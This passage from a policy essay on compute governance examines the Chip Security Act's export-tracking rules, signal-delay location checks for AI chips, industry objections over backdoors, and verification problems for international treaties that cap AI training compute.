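The Commerce Department would choose among these and could vary the requirements by region and company. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Japan, while a reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might have to install location software. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined a mechanism only broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security feature. The later list makes it much clearer that a company may be able to comply without changing its chips.

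The rule covers AI chips already under export controls, and close equivalents, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches. It applies only when somebody exports a chip, sends it on to another country, or changes its user or use within a foreign country. A chip that the same company has used in Malaysia since 2025 would therefore stay outside the rule until it left the country or its user or use changed.

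The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't help California enforce a testing law. The amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but it doesn't clearly forbid such controls.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the June deadlines would fall as follows.

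| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| Late September 2027 | Commerce publishes proposed rules |
| End of 2027 | Final rule, with mechanisms required for covered exports |
| End of 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years |
| End of 2030 | Last date for requiring stronger mechanisms on the basis of that first assessment |

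Rehman argues that these deadlines are much too long, and notes that the 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the main requirement instead of a year. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Random or short-notice visits would fix this at little cost, and Commerce could ask for them in its rule.

Legislators weakened the text between March and June in ways that may matter more than the dates. The committee version that Rehman quotes required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and reports of chips that failed a check. The June version requires mechanisms only to the extent that they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and under it the final rule "may" include the reporting requirement. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness,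 conflicted with national security, and left it unable to deal with foreign chips by other means.

Commerce could keep a record of the location and user of every covered chip abroad, but it wouldn't have to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since the record would start the chip register that several testing schemes need and would be much harder to reconstruct years later.

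### How signal delay shows where a chip is

In the location check, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip the same kind of signed challenge as in attestation and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of delay. A cautious inspector would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond, because light travels faster through air than through glass.

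Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometres of the server, or 750 on the cautious figure, while Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. The owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but couldn't make it seem closer.

A late answer proves very little, because a busy network can also delay a chip that is where it is supposed to be. When a border is nearby, the check also needs landmark servers close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer within about a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border. The chip would use part of that time to sign its answer.

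The check fails if someone steals a chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. The remedies are the same as for other signed reports.

A more ordinary problem is that chips break down and stop responding. If 5 per cent of the chips in a fleet of 100,000 broke down in a year, 5,000 would stop responding. That is more than the 3,200 needed for a 90-day run at the EU's threshold, so a company could move 3,200 chips and claim they had broken down. Inspectors would need to see the dead chips, or at least reliable records of their disposal.

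### The dispute over feasibility and back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him during technical discussions that they could of course track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

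Foster has a stake in the bill's success, so his account alone is weak evidence. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The Act also accepts audits and signed statements, which are plainly possible. The association's objection is reasonable only if it means that location software might not withstand owners who want to defeat it, and nobody has tested that at scale.

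Nvidia's public statements have mostly been about a different kind of control. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that hackers could exploit a built-in way to disable a chip, and he rejected the comparison with phone-finding features because users control those.

This is a strong argument against a secret off switch, and it partly applies to the licensing schemes in the previous section, which would give attackers a valuable key to steal. It is much weaker against a location check that the owner knows about and that can't stop the chip. Such a check still adds firmware that could contain mistakes, so outsiders should be able to examine it.

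China raised its own objection a few days before Reber's post. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers within American export limits. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and China published no evidence that they did. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

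The episode suggests that a manufacturer can lose sales over a control that doesn't exist yet. A foreign buyer can't easily tell whether firmware that reports a location could do anything else, and the buyer's government may have its own reasons to encourage suspicion, such as helping domestic chipmakers.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Nvidia's objections to kill switches would apply much more directly to that bill.

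### How long the controls would take to matter

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 0.16 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, assuming each chip is as fast as an H100. If controls covered 99 per cent of today's chips, one owner holding all of the remaining 202,000 could still carry out six such runs at once.

Old chips would take a long time to disappear. If owners retired a fifth of the remaining stock each year, about a third would still be working after five years and a tenth after ten. Old chips use more electricity for each operation, which deters businesses that compete on price but may not deter someone who wants to avoid a test.

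The leading developers would come under control sooner, because they replace their hardware quickly. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would provide only an eighth of it after three years. A rule for the largest new models could therefore work reasonably well while millions of uncontrolled chips remained in use, though those chips could still be used to train models above a fixed compute threshold.

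| Route | Chips it could reach | Likely timing | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | New exports, and chips that change hands abroad | From the end of 2027, if Congress passes the bill | American owners; chips that stay put |
| Firmware update | Existing chips with suitable security features | Within about a year of a decision, on Petrie's 2024 estimate | Owners who refuse the update |
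| Sealed enclosures or new network cards | Clusters that inspectors know about | No reliable estimate; prototypes only | Hidden clusters |
| Controls built into new chips | New production | Widespread between 2030 and 2034, on the estimates given earlier | Old chips and foreign makers |

Firmware updates seem to be the quickest way to reach existing chips, but the manufacturer can't install them on a machine whose owner keeps it offline. Smuggled chips would be the last to get the update. A domestic regulator is in a better position, because it can order known owners to install the new firmware and require a signed report from each chip confirming the update. The manufacturer would also have to prevent anyone from going back to the old version.

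Enclosures need more labour. A cluster of 32,000 chips has 4,000 servers if each holds eight chips. If each team could seal 20 servers a day, five teams would finish the cluster in 40 working days. At that pace, they would need about a century to seal every leading AI chip in the world, so a government would have to start with the largest clusters and might never reach the smallest.

**Chips from other makers** would fall outside an American rule. Analysts put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 7.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly four-fifths of an H100's. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 41,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A heavy requirement on American chips would also push some foreign buyers towards Huawei. A location check is probably too small a burden to have much of this effect, but a licence that Washington could refuse to renew would be a serious reason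 to buy elsewhere.

The defence bill addresses this problem in a separate measure, which, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, would push allies to sell less chipmaking equipment to China. This might reduce the number of uncontrolled chips, but only an agreement with China could put controls in the chips it still makes.

### Proposed treaties and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements in July 2026. Four of them set compute thresholds and would ban training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming chips as fast as the H100 running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

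| Ban above | Chips for a 90-day run | Approximate power | Time needed on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts | 83 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | 14 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 megawatts | 58 days |

A secret training run above 10^27 FLOP would need one of the world's larger data centres, or several big ones, unless it took much longer than 90 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP could use a cluster that fits in an ordinary building, so a state enforcing a limit at that level would have to track nearly every chip. Scher and colleagues propose that limit and would therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

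The lower limit would also require companies to stop doing things they already do. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, three times the limit, and then published its weights. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would require fewer concessions at first, but at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues measured, a model trained just below that threshold in two years would be as good as one trained with about 7 × 10^27 FLOP today. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and persuade one another each time.

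The last column shows how quickly a state could openly break an agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over 500,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week, even if it had some difficulty keeping so many chips busy. Diplomats could hardly agree on a response in that time. This is the best argument for including some form of gating in a ban. An agreement that only required tests would be less fragile, because the model could still be tested late.

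### What each side would have to trust

Signed reports would work between rivals only if the United States trusted reports from Huawei's chips, and China trusted that American firmware sent accurate reports on Chinese data centres and no other data. After the H20 dispute, neither country seems likely to rely on the other's chips alone.

They could instead use separate inspection devices, built to a design that both sides had examined. The host would still worry that a device contained a hidden transmitter, so it could take some apart at random. If the inspectors brought 100 devices, five of them rigged, and the host dismantled 50, it would have a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. This helps only if the host's engineers can recognise a rigged device when they open it. The inspectors would need seals or cameras to show that the host hadn't altered the devices it installed.

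Inspections and hardware evidence cover different ways of cheating. Suppose two states agreed to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each would first declare its chips and large training runs. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites, count the chips and check the seals, while power meters and signed records showed which clusters had been training. The inspectors would then pick parts of the declared runs to repeat on a machine both sides trusted. If the records didn't match, or if intelligence pointed to an undeclared site, they could demand a challenge inspection.

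Intelligence agencies would have to do most of the searching for secret data centres, because a device cannot report from a site where nobody has installed it. They could combine several weak sources of evidence. If satellites had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a site within a year, and purchase records and informants each had a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 55 per cent, provided the three were independent. They may not be, since a state that hides a building well will probably also be careful about its purchases and staff.

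Licences raise a harder problem of trust. If chips needed signatures from both governments, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If each government licensed its own chips, it could approve its own violations. An international body with several key holders would avoid giving one rival a veto, but the largest powers might not accept its control over the chips their hospitals, banks and armies use. Hardware that only verifies claims doesn't create this problem, so states may accept it sooner.

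### Why states might refuse

A government that is ahead in AI would give up part of its lead under a ban, while one that is behind may suspect that the ban is meant to keep it behind. Both could still gain if they thought the danger was great enough. Some governments don't think it is, and better verification wouldn't change their minds.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because visits to a data centre could expose military work. Exempting military sites would let a state move a forbidden training run into one, but including them would require access that armed forces rarely give. A compromise would be to let inspectors count and seal the chips at military sites without seeing what else was there, and to limit how many chips those sites could have.

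Countries outside the agreement could also attract developers who wanted to avoid it. Members could refuse to sell chips to those countries, but this would work only while members controlled most of the supply, and it would give those countries less reason to cooperate.

Nuclear weapons agreements show that rivals can accept intrusive checks. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. But the inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and hadn't resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Nuclear inspectors also had an easier job in one respect, because each side had a limited number of missiles and bombers and no commercial use for them. There are millions of AI chips, and they are used commercially. A state that stopped inspections could therefore lose its competitors' trust but still use its chips for ordinary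 purposes.
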